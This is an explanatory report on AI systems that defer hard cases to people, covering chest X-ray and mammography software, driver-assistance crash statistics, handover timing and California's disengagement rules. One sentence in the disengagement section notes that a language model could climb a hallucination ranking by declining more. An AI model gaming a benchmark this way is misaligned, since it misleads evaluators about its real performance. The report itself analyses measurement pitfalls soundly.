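That patient should not have been in the group. Of the 188 people with infiltrates, 161 had signs of an acute respiratory illness in their records, and the radiologists concluded that these people needed a diagnostic examination rather than a preventive one. A rule that sent everyone with such signs to a radiologist could have removed more than half of the 290 significant misses without improving the software. Another 19 people with infiltrates were having follow-up images during or after treatment for a known problem. In nine of those cases, the software had marked the problem on the first image but missed it on the later one.

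The team's other remedy was to have a second program read each image and to sign it off only if both programs agreed. In the review, the team expected this to eliminate clinically significant errors. When Бажин and colleagues tried it on the 411 missed cases, a second program caught 130, including 74 of the 290 significant ones. The result depended on which program came second, and one caught more than a third of the cases it received while another caught none of its 53.

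A second program also lowers coverage, because it declines some normal images that the first would have signed off. Бажин and colleagues estimate that the number signed off could fall by 15% to 20%. Radiologists would then have roughly 47,000 to 63,000 more images to read, or 640 to 850 for each significant miss caught. The researchers conclude that error-free sorting is impossible with current technology and that decisions about adoption should weigh benefit to the public against harm.

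### The case for adoption

The main argument for letting software report normal chest X-rays is that there are too few radiologists. Nash, Vaz and colleagues report in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) that the United Kingdom has 30% fewer than it needs, a shortfall expected to reach 40% by 2028. An estimated 330,000 X-rays there have waited more than 30 days for a report. The delay may harm patients whose X-rays are abnormal, even if a radiologist eventually reads them perfectly. If software removed normal images from the queue, radiologists could reach the abnormal ones sooner.

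The savings could be considerable where most people are healthy. The Moscow team calculated a 43.7% reduction in costs. But Schalekamp and colleagues point out that reading time will fall by a smaller percentage than the number of images, because normal images are the quickest to read.

Radiologists also make mistakes. In the review, their sensitivity on chest X-rays ranges from 53.6% to 95.5%, depending on their experience and the disease. Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, used another Oxipit program to look for missed findings in 25,104 images that radiologists at two Dutch hospitals had already reported. The program flagged 5,289 images, a radiologist employed by Oxipit picked out 47 of them, and the hospitals confirmed 35 clinically relevant misses, or 0.14% of all images. One was a spot on the lung that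 turned out to be a metastasis of ovarian cancer.

The true rate was probably higher, because the study could find only mistakes that the program flagged, and Oxipit's radiologist spent about three seconds on average on each flagged image. Even so, 0.14% is of the same order as the miss rate in Moscow, which suggests that autonomous sign-off at check-ups may be about as safe as ordinary practice. The two studies used different patients and different ways of finding errors, so comparing them can't show which is safer.

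Even if the program and radiologists missed similar numbers of abnormalities, their misses might not be equally harmful. In a second Danish study, described in AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?*, Plesner found that the program's mistakes were on average potentially more serious than the radiologists', probably because radiologists take the patient's symptoms into account. Plesner wanted a trial in live use before hospitals adopted such software widely.

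### Who is liable for a miss

ChestLink's European approval does not allow British hospitals to use it autonomously. As Nash and colleagues explain, the UK's rules on medical radiation require a human to sign the final report. The rules also define a report as an evaluation that considers why the doctor requested the image. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal, but a program given only the image cannot take the smoking or symptoms into account. Under data protection law, patients may also have the right to refuse a diagnosis made solely by a machine.

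Even if Parliament changed the radiation rules, it would still be unclear who was liable for a missed cancer. The instructions for current radiology software typically make the health professional who uses it responsible for every decision, which makes little sense if no professional has looked at the image. Some people argue that the manufacturer should be liable, and others the hospital trust that chose the program. Nash and colleagues expect the courts to settle part of the question, but want liability agreed before hospitals start reporting X-rays this way. Patients also seem wary. In a survey by the Royal College of Radiologists, 80% of respondents supported the use of AI in radiology, but only 5% supported its autonomous use.

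Liability matters more here than for software that assists a radiologist, because a miss can stay hidden: normally nobody looks again at an image the software has signed off until the patient becomes ill. Nash and colleagues therefore propose that radiologists regularly read a random sample of the images that the software has called normal. The sample would have to be large, because at the Moscow rate, 1,000 signed-off images would contain on average about one significant miss, and an audit of that size would find none about 40% of the time.

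## Breast screening: what happens to the cases passed to doctors

When ChestLink leaves an image to a radiologist, the patient's result depends on how well the radiologist reads it. Breast screening offers good evidence on this step, because researchers have both simulated deferral on large collections of old mammograms (breast X-rays) and run trials. One trial followed women for two years to find the cancers that screening had missed.

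Suppose a program decides 600 of 1,000 cases without an error, and doctors err on 5% of the 400 it defers. The whole process makes 20 errors, or 2%. If the doctors err on 8% of the deferred cases, the process makes 32 errors, or 3.2%, although the program's selective error is still zero. Whether deferral helps also depends on how often the doctors erred without the program. The table assumes they erred on 2% of the 600 easy cases and 5% of the 400 hard ones.

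| | Errors on the 600 easy cases | Errors on the 400 hard cases | Whole-process error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors decide everything | 12 | 20 | 3.2% |
| Program decides the easy cases, doctors read the rest as before | 0 | 20 | 2.0% |
| Program decides the easy cases, doctors err on 8% of the rest | 0 | 32 | 3.2% |

A rise of three percentage points in the doctors' error rate on the hard cases adds 12 errors, which cancels the 12 that the program removes. A forecast can miss this if it applies the doctors' average error rate to cases that are harder than average, or if it assumes that doctors read the hard cases just as they did when easy ones were mixed in.

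### A zero with nobody reading the rest

Some studies of deferral leave out the human step. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* tests a program on 917 images of single cells from cervical smears. The program averages two networks and makes no errors until coverage exceeds 72.8%. All 25 of its errors are therefore among the remaining 249 or so images, and it gets 10% of those wrong.

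No cytologist read those 249 images for the study, so the error rate of the whole process is unknown. If a cytologist erred on 5% of them, the total error rate would be about 1.4%. If the cytologist made as many errors on those images as the program did, the total would be 2.7%, the same as the program's error rate at full coverage. Fourteen of the program's 25 errors were abnormal cells it called normal, the more dangerous mistake in screening. According to the study, the 72.8% is not a clinically validated threshold. The figure also comes from the same test results that it describes.

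### Decision referral in German screening

In Germany's breast screening programme, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and suspicious cases go to a consensus conference. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) simulates "decision referral", in which software takes over some of one radiologist's decisions. The software was made by the Berlin company Vara, which funded the study. It gives each examination a score between 0 and 1 for the likelihood of cancer, and classifies those below a lower threshold as normal and those above an upper threshold as suspicious. The radiologist decides the rest.

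The researchers set both thresholds on separate data and then tested the method at two screening sites that had supplied none of the training data. The test included 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations, weighted to match the mix in the screening programme.

| | Decided by software | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 0% | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Software alone | 100% | 84.6% | 91.3% |
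| Decision referral | about 65% | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The software correctly cleared 63.0% of examinations as normal. The rest of the 65% is an estimate of the share it flagged as suspicious, based on the upper threshold, which was set to flag 2% of normal examinations.

The software was worse than the radiologist overall, but it improved the result because it was better on the cases where it was confident. Sensitivity rose because the software, using the upper threshold, flagged cancers that one radiologist had missed and the other had found. Clearing normal images, as ChestLink does, could not have raised sensitivity, since it can only remove cancers that the radiologist might have found.

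In a population with 6 cancers per 1,000 women, the combination would find one more cancer for every 6,400 women screened and send about ten fewer healthy women per 1,000 to the consensus conference. Changing the thresholds can shift this balance. One setting cleared 73.8% of examinations and kept sensitivity about the same as the radiologist's. Another cleared 44.5% and raised sensitivity to 93.3%, but lowered specificity to 91.0%.

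### What the simulation took for granted

No radiologist in the study worked with the software. Leibig and colleagues used the radiologists' original decision on each deferred examination, so the calculation accounts for deferred cases being harder than average, but not for any change in how radiologists read them. It also treats the software's confident decisions as final. In the workflow that the researchers propose, a radiologist would see a prefilled normal report for each cleared examination, and a warning after marking as normal an examination that the software had classified as suspicious. The radiologist could overrule either one, rightly or wrongly.

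The radiologist would also see a different mix of cases. Leibig and colleagues say that cancer was about as common among the referred examinations as in the whole population, but that seems to cover only the examinations the software was unsure about. In the proposed workflow, the radiologist would also read the suspicious ones. The lower threshold was set to keep 97% of cancers, and about 37% of normal examinations would remain, so cancer would be roughly 2.6 times as common among the examinations the radiologist reads as in the whole population. A radiologist who expects more cancer may look harder or may flag more healthy women, and past decisions, made with the original mix of cases, can't show which would happen.

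Another limit is that the test included only cancers that screening had found, so the sensitivity of ordinary double reading was 100% by construction. The 89.8% sensitivity is an improvement on a single radiologist, but it does not cover interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds after a normal result.

### Learning when the doctor is more likely to be right

A low confidence score is a reason to defer to a doctor only if the doctor would do better than the program. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system Google researchers developed to make this comparison. CoDoC, which appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, works on top of an existing diagnostic program and does not process images. For each past case, it learns from the program's score, the clinician's opinion and whether the patient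 had the disease.

Suppose the program's score for a new case is z, and the program would say "no cancer". Deferring changes the outcome only if the clinician would say "cancer". That is a gain if the woman has cancer and a loss if she is healthy. CoDoC therefore defers when

λ × f(z, clinician says cancer | cancer) > (1 − λ) × f(z, clinician says cancer | healthy)

Here f is how often that score and that opinion occur together among women with cancer or among healthy women, and λ is the weight given to sensitivity relative to specificity. The same reasoning applies when the program would classify a case as "cancer" and the clinician would say "no cancer". CoDoC estimates the four frequencies from past cases and smooths them, so a few unusual patients don't determine the threshold. It did about as well as the simpler threshold search of Leibig and colleagues with plenty of data, and better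 when fewer than 1,000 cases were available for tuning.

The main test used the mammograms of 25,856 women at two English centres. Of these women, 414 had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. In the two CoDoC rows, deferred cases went to the usual British double reading, with a third opinion if necessary.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First reader | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
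| Software alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |

The setting with fewer false alarms reduces the error rate of the whole process, counting both missed cancers and false alarms, from about 4.4% under double reading to 3.6%. It also reduces the number of human readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. Google DeepMind's *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) reports a 25% fall in false alarms, and the abstract of the 2022 paper gives the same figure. But the specificities in the table imply a fall of about 20%, from 38 to 31 per 1,000 women.

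The other setting is harder to recommend. Compared with double reading, it finds about one more cancer for every 1,800 women but causes about 18 more false alarms for each extra cancer found. The paper describes its specificity as "non-inferior" because the statistical test allowed a loss of up to five percentage points. A loss of that size would mean 49 more false alarms per 1,000 women screened.

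The sensitivities are lower than in the German study largely because a cancer that nobody saw at screening can still count as missed if it is diagnosed during the 39 months of follow-up. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a later study of five NHS screening services with the same length of follow-up, reported a sensitivity of 43.7% for first readers and 54.1% for Google's software.

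CoDoC also gives a clear example of when deferral is pointless. Dvijotham and colleagues applied it to five commercial programs that read chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis in Bangladesh. It improved three of them. For the two best programs, deferral offered almost no gain, even when the researchers gave the deferral rule an unfair advantage by fitting it to the test data, because the radiologists were too rarely right where those programs were wrong.

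All these results again reuse old opinions. Dvijotham and Cemgil call the research "purely theoretical", and according to the paper, measuring the real effect would require studies in which clinicians work with the system.

### Telling people that the software was unsure

Dvijotham had already worked on an experiment that tested the assumption directly, though with wildlife photographs. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) used pictures from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. The task was to say whether a picture contained an animal, which can be difficult if the animal is distant or camouflaged. A program decided the clear cases and deferred about 1% of the pictures.

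The researchers recruited 198 people online, trained them briefly and showed each of them 80 deferred pictures. They randomly assigned each picture to one of four conditions: no message, a statement that the program had deferred, the program's prediction, or both the statement and the prediction.

With no message, people were right 58.4% of the time. When the message said only that the program had deferred, accuracy rose to 61.9%. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrated harder because they inferred that the picture was difficult, but they did not test this explanation. Across all conditions, showing the prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%.

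The harm came from pictures the program got wrong. When people saw only its wrong prediction, they were right 41.9% of the time, worse than tossing a coin. Wrong predictions had a larger effect than correct ones, because people already tended to agree with the program where it was right. People were also most easily influenced when they were unsure, and a deferral system selects the pictures that make people unsure.

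The pictures that the program got wrong were also harder for people. Without seeing a prediction, participants were right on 66.3% of the pictures that the program had classified correctly and 50.5% of those it had got wrong. The 80 pictures contained equal numbers of each. Among all the deferred pictures, the program was right on 57.7%, and with that mix the participants would have been right on about 60%. Handing over the pictures would therefore have improved accuracy very little. Individual volunteers had been right about 96% of the time on the full collection, so a forecast based on that figure would have greatly overestimated the benefit of deferral.

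Radiologists have far more training than these participants, and Bondi and colleagues do not expect the specific results to carry over to other tasks. Two experts on the Serengeti pictures also did better when told of the deferral, but that sample is too small to show much. Still, one sentence on the screen changed accuracy by 3.5 percentage points, slightly more than the change that eliminated the benefit in the example of 1,000 cases. The experiment also supports Leibig and colleagues' choice to hide the software's result until the radiologist has decided.

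### Trials that followed the whole process

The largest randomised trial is Sweden's MASAI, in which about 106,000 women had either standard double reading or AI-supported screening. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report outcomes over the following two years.

| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
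| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

These figures cover the software and the radiologists together, which a simulation cannot do. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the image-reading workload fell by 44%.

The headline of AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* overstates the evidence. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that the rate was no more than 20% higher with AI, and it narrowly did. The rise in sensitivity is better established but also needs careful interpretation. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared in the next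 two years with AI. Many of the other extra cancers found at screening would presumably have surfaced later, and some might never have caused symptoms.

In MASAI, the software decided no case alone, so the trial did not test abstention in the sense used here. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious spots for the radiologists. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The trial reduced reading work by dropping the second reader for scores of 1 to 9, so its results cannot show what happens when nobody reads an examination.

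*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports a Spanish trial, led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot, in which software classed low-risk examinations as normal without a radiologist and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. All 31,301 women also had standard double reading, so the two methods can be compared on the same examinations.

The AI strategy reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised the number of cancers found from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. But Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the share of women recalled for further tests also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%. That is about seven more recalls per 1,000 women, one of which found a cancer. The strategy failed the trial's test for keeping recalls at an acceptable level. The increases in detection and recalls occurred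 with ordinary digital mammography. With tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast, both stayed about the same and the workload fell by 65.5%.

In the trial, radiologists read a little over a third of the examinations. About one in 50 of those led to a cancer being found, compared with one in 160 under standard reading. The radiologists recalled about 15% of the women whose images they read. The extra recalls may have occurred because readers flag more healthy women when disease is more common, but the AI support could equally explain them. Separating the two explanations would require radiologists to read the same reduced set of examinations with and without the software's marks.

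Every woman in the trial also had standard double reading, so a radiologist could still catch a cancer that the software had cleared. This protected the women, but it also meant that the trial did not test a programme in which two thirds of women rely on the software alone. A higher detection rate doesn't show how safe such a programme would be, because it leaves out missed cancers. Interval cancers among women whose images no radiologist had read would be the more important result.

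Software can also decline examinations before anyone measures its accuracy. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports on 17,421 women who attended screening in the Aberdeen area in 2023. An IT error kept the images of 4,992 women from reaching the software. The software's own exclusion criteria then ruled out another 1,260 examinations, or 10.4% of those that remained. After these and smaller exclusions, the evaluation covered 10,889 women. Routine screening found 106 cancers among them, and the software helped find 11 more.

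That is one additional cancer per 1,000 women evaluated, but only 0.6 per 1,000 women who attended. A screening service can fix the IT error, and cancer was about as common among the women affected by it as among the others. The exclusion criteria are part of the product, so a service that used this software to save readings would also need radiologists to read the excluded examinations. It might also need to reset the threshold. When Google's software ran alongside normal screening at 12 NHS sites, the new images differed enough from the old ones that the researchers had to recalibrate the threshold.

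## Driver assistance that returns control to the driver

When a car returns control, the driver may have only seconds to respond and may have been looking elsewhere, whereas a radiologist can take several minutes over a mammogram that software has declined. Because driving is continuous, coverage is the share of miles that the system drives, and selective error is the number of crashes per assisted mile.

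The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, defines the main types of system in an order that requires companies to report crashes, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). In supervised assistance, known as Level 2, the car can steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver must stay fully engaged throughout. In conditional automation, or Level 3, the car does all the driving in some circumstances, and the driver must be ready to take over when it asks. (Higher levels need no driver to take over.)

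The maker decides on which roads, at what speeds and in what weather a system may operate. General Motors' Super Cruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, works only on mapped roads and abstains on all others. *GM's path to full autonomy* (Ali, 2025) reports that North America had more than 600,000 miles of these mapped roads in October 2025.

A disengagement is the moment when automated driving ends, either because the system returns control or because the driver takes over. Drivers do much of the abstaining, for instance by switching the system off before a difficult junction. With supervised assistance, they also correct the system's mistakes while it is on, so the crash rate per assisted mile measures the combined performance of car and driver.

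### Easier miles

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system despite its name. In November 2025, Tesla reported 715 major collisions in more than 3.6 billion North American miles with FSD on. Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025) reported this as one every 5.1 million miles, compared with a US average of one every 699,000. Tesla concluded that a driver using FSD was seven times less likely to have an accident.

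The two figures cover different crashes. In its own data, Tesla counts a collision as major if it sets off an airbag or another single-use restraint. For the US average, Tesla used a government sample of police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed away, and counted all the vehicles involved. A car towed with its airbags intact therefore adds to the US average but not to Tesla's own total. Koopman (2025) also points out in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that the average American car is more than 12 years old and often lacks safety features that are standard on new ones. Some errors make Tesla look worse by comparison, because many crashes are never reported to the police and so are missing from the US average.

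A closer comparison is with Teslas that people drive themselves, with features such as automatic emergency braking active. Those cars had a major collision about every 2.2 million miles, according to figures in Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. This comparison reduces the sevenfold advantage to about 2.3-fold. Part of the remaining advantage comes from the roads where people use the system.

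In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, Goodall (2023) worked out the size of this effect for Autopilot, Tesla's older system, using the company's reports from 2018 to 2021. Teslas on Autopilot had a 43% lower crash rate than manually driven Teslas with the same safety features. But 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 mph, which Goodall treated as freeways, compared with about 30% of manual miles. In a separate study of ordinary American drivers, crashes were 2.01 times as frequent per mile off freeways as on them.

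If the freeway crash rate is 1, these shares give the following averages for a system with no effect on safety:

- Autopilot's roads: 0.93 × 1 + 0.07 × 2.01 = 1.07
- Manual drivers' roads: 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 2.01 = 1.71

The choice of roads where Autopilot is used would alone make its crash rate 37% lower. After adjusting for road choice, Goodall found an advantage of only 10%. For comparisons with the general public, adjusting for the age of Tesla owners would also raise the reported crash rates by 11%.

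The 10% is a rough figure. The shares of freeway miles came from a study of only 28 cars, and the 2.01 includes many crashes too minor to set off an airbag. In the same data, airbag crashes alone were about equally frequent on and off freeways, but there were only about nine. By contrast, in Tesla's much larger 2025 dataset, major collisions in manual driving were 3.5 times as frequent off highways as on them. At that ratio, the choice of roads would account for more than the whole 43%.

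The 2025 data come from Tesla's *Article 39*, which the company compiled to win approval for FSD in Europe. EVwire (2026) reports that the Netherlands approved FSD in April 2026 and that four other countries had followed by 10 June. The next table covers January to October 2025 in North America. The last two rows are calculated from the published counts.

| Type of road | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | Major collisions per million miles, FSD | Major collisions per million miles, manual | Difference |
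|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.12 | 0.21 | −45% |
| Arterial | 11% | 10% | 0.14 | 0.46 | −69% |
| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | 0.38 | 0.76 | −50% |
| Local access | 4% | 11% | 0.60 | 1.00 | −40% |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.51 | −61% |
| All roads, with FSD miles reweighted to the manual mix | | | 0.26 | 0.51 | −48% |

If FSD had made no difference on any type of road, its larger share of highway miles would still have produced 22% fewer major collisions per mile. Tesla deserves credit for publishing the breakdown, which lets readers correct for this effect.

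The remaining 48% could still include easier miles. Tesla says it can't control for traffic, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation, and that these may influence when drivers turn the system on. Koopman mentions reports that FSD switches off in sun glare, which is hard for people too. When it does, the driver handles the difficult stretch manually, and a crash there raises the manual crash rate that FSD is compared with. A study would have the same problem if it compared a screening program's errors on the X-rays it accepted with radiologists' errors on a set that included all the ones it declined.

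The cars probably also differ. The FSD miles are only from cars with Tesla's Hardware 4 computer, while the manual total is so large that it must include most of the fleet. For such differences to explain the whole 48%, manual miles would have to be about 1.9 times as dangerous as FSD miles on the same type of road. Weather alone is unlikely to have that large an effect, but the effects of several smaller differences could multiply to reach it. Koopman thinks that a like-for-like comparison could even show FSD to be more dangerous, and that Tesla's November report supports no conclusion either way. The later breakdown by road type makes a real benefit more plausible, but the size of any benefit is still unknown.

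Researchers could avoid this problem by comparing all crashes of cars that have the system, whether it was on or off, with those of similar cars without it. This would be the driving equivalent of measuring whole-process error, because miles that the system declined would still count. A maker could therefore gain nothing by handing difficult miles back to the driver.

### Crashes just after a handover

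Suppose a system hands back control in heavy rain, and the driver skids and crashes eight seconds later. Whether this counts as a crash with the system on depends on how recently the system must have been active. Tesla includes a crash in FSD's record if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before impact. The version of NHTSA's order in force since 16 June 2025 uses 30 seconds.

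Tesla would therefore have to report the crash in the rain to NHTSA if an airbag went off, but its own statistics would list it under manual driving. The crash would be missing from FSD's record and would also make the comparison group look worse.

In the table above, FSD had 382 major collisions. At the manual rate on the same mix of roads, it would have had about 752. Erasing this advantage would take about 370 more crashes between five and 30 seconds after a disengagement, almost as many as Tesla counted in total. That seems unlikely, but a smaller number would still shrink the advantage.

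Outsiders can't easily check this because Tesla withholds relevant details of its NHTSA reports from the public. Koopman says no other company withholds as much. The order lets companies request confidentiality for the software version, the description of the crash, and whether the car was within its operating conditions.

A wide window can also include crashes that have nothing to do with the system. If a driver switches it off at a motorway exit, drives normally for 25 seconds and then hits another car, the driver has probably made an ordinary mistake. NHTSA collects these reports to look for defects, so it makes sense for the agency to gather too many and discard some. A maker presenting a safety record could publish the number of crashes within five, ten and 30 seconds of a disengagement, so that readers could judge how much the count depends on the window.

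The order also covers some crashes that Tesla doesn't count as major collisions, such as one in which a Tesla kills a pedestrian without setting off its own airbags. Companies must report any Level 2 crash in which someone is killed or taken to hospital, a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist is hit, or an airbag goes off in any of the vehicles. The 2025 version dropped the requirement to report Level 2 crashes in which a vehicle was merely towed away, but kept it for Level 3 and above. In May 2026 the agency asked to extend the reporting scheme for three years with the 30-second window unchanged, according to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026).

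### How long drivers need

Tesla says its five-second window allows for the time drivers need to recognise a hazard and take control. Koopman replies that people can need much longer when something unexpected happens.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, measured how long drivers take to resume control when there is no emergency. Twenty-six people sat in a simulator that drove itself along a motorway at 70 mph and occasionally prompted them to take over. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds. The median was about 4.6 seconds when they had nothing else to do and about 6.1 seconds when they were reading, so most of them would have needed more than Tesla's five seconds while reading.

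These drivers were under no pressure to hurry. A review of 129 studies, *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), found that people took over faster in urgent situations and more slowly if they were holding a device such as a phone. But drivers who respond quickly may not have full control right away. In another simulator experiment, *Transition to Manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014), drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation switched off. By that measure, even NHTSA's window is slightly too short.

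People in a simulator know they can't be hurt, so the exact times may not carry over to real roads. Even so, these times make it hard to defend five seconds as the point after which a crash is unrelated to the handover, particularly for Level 3 systems, whose drivers may legitimately be reading.

### California's count of disengagements

California required companies testing automated vehicles on its roads to report disengagements every year. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined these as cases where the technology failed or where safe operation required the automated mode to end. Test vehicles drove more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). The totals exclude tests in other states, on private roads and in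 simulation, all Level 2 systems, and vehicles operating under a commercial deployment permit.

The department says the reports aren't designed for comparing companies. A disengagement is an abstention, and the number of abstentions alone doesn't measure errors. Suppose two companies test identical software on identical streets. One tells its test drivers to take over whenever they have any doubt, and they do so every 1,000 miles. The other tells them to wait until a crash seems likely, and they take over every 10,000 miles. The second company looks ten times better by miles per disengagement, even though its test is more dangerous. The hallucination ranking had the opposite fault, since a language model could improve its position by declining more.

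A company can also improve its figure by testing on quieter streets. Because the law depended on whether safe operation "required" a takeover, two companies could classify the same cautious takeover differently.

California has now abandoned the measure. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because it included precautionary and routine takeovers. New rules took effect on 28 April 2026. Under California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), companies testing with a driver on board must instead report collisions, hard braking, miles travelled and takeovers that follow a system failure. Monthly reports began on 26 August, and the first quarterly ones were due by 30 September.

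The maker of a Level 3 car already on sale must report each case it learns of in which the driver took over because of a system failure. It doesn't have to give the time or place if the car is privately owned.

The new measure removes the penalty for cautious test drivers, but it may leave out some important cases. The California DMV defines a system failure as a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from driving reliably. If every component is working but the software misjudges a cyclist, a company might decide that the driver's intervention doesn't count. Reports of hard braking may catch some of these cases. The DMV says stakeholders asked for the narrower measure to avoid burdensome reporting of routine events. That aim is reasonable, but companies still have to make a similar judgement about what to count.

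### Who is responsible during a handover

With supervised assistance, the driver is responsible for watching the road before, during and after a handover. Level 3 needs different rules because a driver who is allowed to look away can't be expected to respond at once.

UN Regulation 157, which governs automated lane-keeping systems of this kind, calls the request to take over a transition demand. The car must keep driving while it waits for the driver to respond. If the driver doesn't, the car starts to stop, but no sooner than ten seconds after the demand began, unless a severe failure forces it to act immediately. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation now allows, the car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds. The slowest people in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment took longer than that to respond, so the car needs this fallback for when it abstains and the driver doesn't take over.

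Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides criminal responsibility at a similar point. While an authorised system is driving, the person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives, but they remain responsible for other matters, such as insurance. The immunity ends if the car issues a transition demand and the person hasn't taken over by the end of the period it allows, although an authorised car must still be able to handle a driver who fails to respond. Under a 2018 law, the insurer pays people injured by a car that was driving itself. The government planned to bring the full 2024 scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

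Mercedes offered such a system, Drive Pilot, which the German authorities approved in December 2021 under Regulation 157. It worked on suitable stretches of motorway at up to 60 km/h, later raised to 95 km/h in Germany. Drivers could watch a film but not sleep, and had to take over within ten seconds of a request. Mercedes accepted that it could be liable if a system fault caused a crash, but drivers were still responsible for taking over when required. In January 2026, after weak demand, the company left Drive Pilot out of its updated S-Class for the time being. GM plans to introduce its own eyes-off system in 2028 (GM, 2026).

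A legal boundary of this kind can settle who pays or who faces prosecution, but it is a poor cutoff for counting crashes. If a driver fails to respond and another car hits the slowing vehicle 12 seconds after the demand, the driver may have lost the immunity, but the crash still began with a handover. A safety record that listed only crashes for which the maker was liable might omit it.

### How many miles without a death are enough

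Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the limit for an error-free test to deaths on the road. Americans were dying at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated vehicles are no worse, they would have to drive, without a single death,

−ln(0.05) / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

Goodall notes that a fleet of 100 cars would need 12.5 years of continuous driving to cover that distance. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

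The distance is no longer an obstacle for supervised systems. In 2025, the FSD cars in the table covered an average of 275 million miles every 44 days. But Koopman points out that Tesla publishes no separate figure for deaths, and even a record without deaths would apply to the system and an attentive driver together, so it would not show how the system would do if the driver stopped watching. After a major software update, it would also be unclear whether miles driven with the old version still count.

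In October 2025, Ali, a product manager at GM, wrote that Super Cruise had driven 545 million hands-free miles with no reported crashes "attributed to the technology". That is about twice Kalra and Paddock's distance, so a reader might take it as proof that Super Cruise is at least as safe as the average American driver.

GM's claim doesn't establish that, because Kalra and Paddock count every death, whoever is at fault, while GM counts only crashes attributed to the technology. GM's terms require drivers to pay attention at all times, so almost any crash can be blamed on a driver who should have prevented it. In the claim, GM also doesn't say how it counts a crash that follows a handover.

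Even a record of no deaths over 545 million miles would need a different benchmark, because the figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles covers every kind of road, while Super Cruise works only on roads GM has mapped. If people driving themselves on those roads had a death rate of 0.5 per 100 million miles, showing that Super Cruise matches it would take about 600 million miles without a death. Super Cruise passed 1 billion hands-free miles in April 2026, but GM's announcement gives no crash figures.

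A clean record over a much shorter distance proves very little. Tesla says its engineering drivers covered 793,000 miles with FSD in Europe without any major or minor collisions "due to" FSD's performance. Manually driven Teslas in North America would average about 1.6 collisions over that distance, counting collisions regardless of fault, and would have none about one time in five. European roads are safer, so a clean record there is even less surprising.

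California's new rules require a company to complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver in an ordinary-sized vehicle before it can apply to test without a safety driver, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). If a company drove those miles without a crash, its true crash rate could still be as high as one every 16,700 miles. The department also requires a structured argument that the vehicle's hardware, software and operations are safe, which is sensible because a crash-free record over that distance could not establish this by itself.

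## Driverless taxis that stop when unsure

A driverless taxi has no human driver to take over, so it can abstain only by stopping or by asking a remote worker for help. Waymo, which runs the best-known service, publishes crash rates far below those of human drivers, but these rates don't count delays caused by stopped cars. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped in the street, and some of them held up an ambulance and fire crews.

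### Stopping and asking for help

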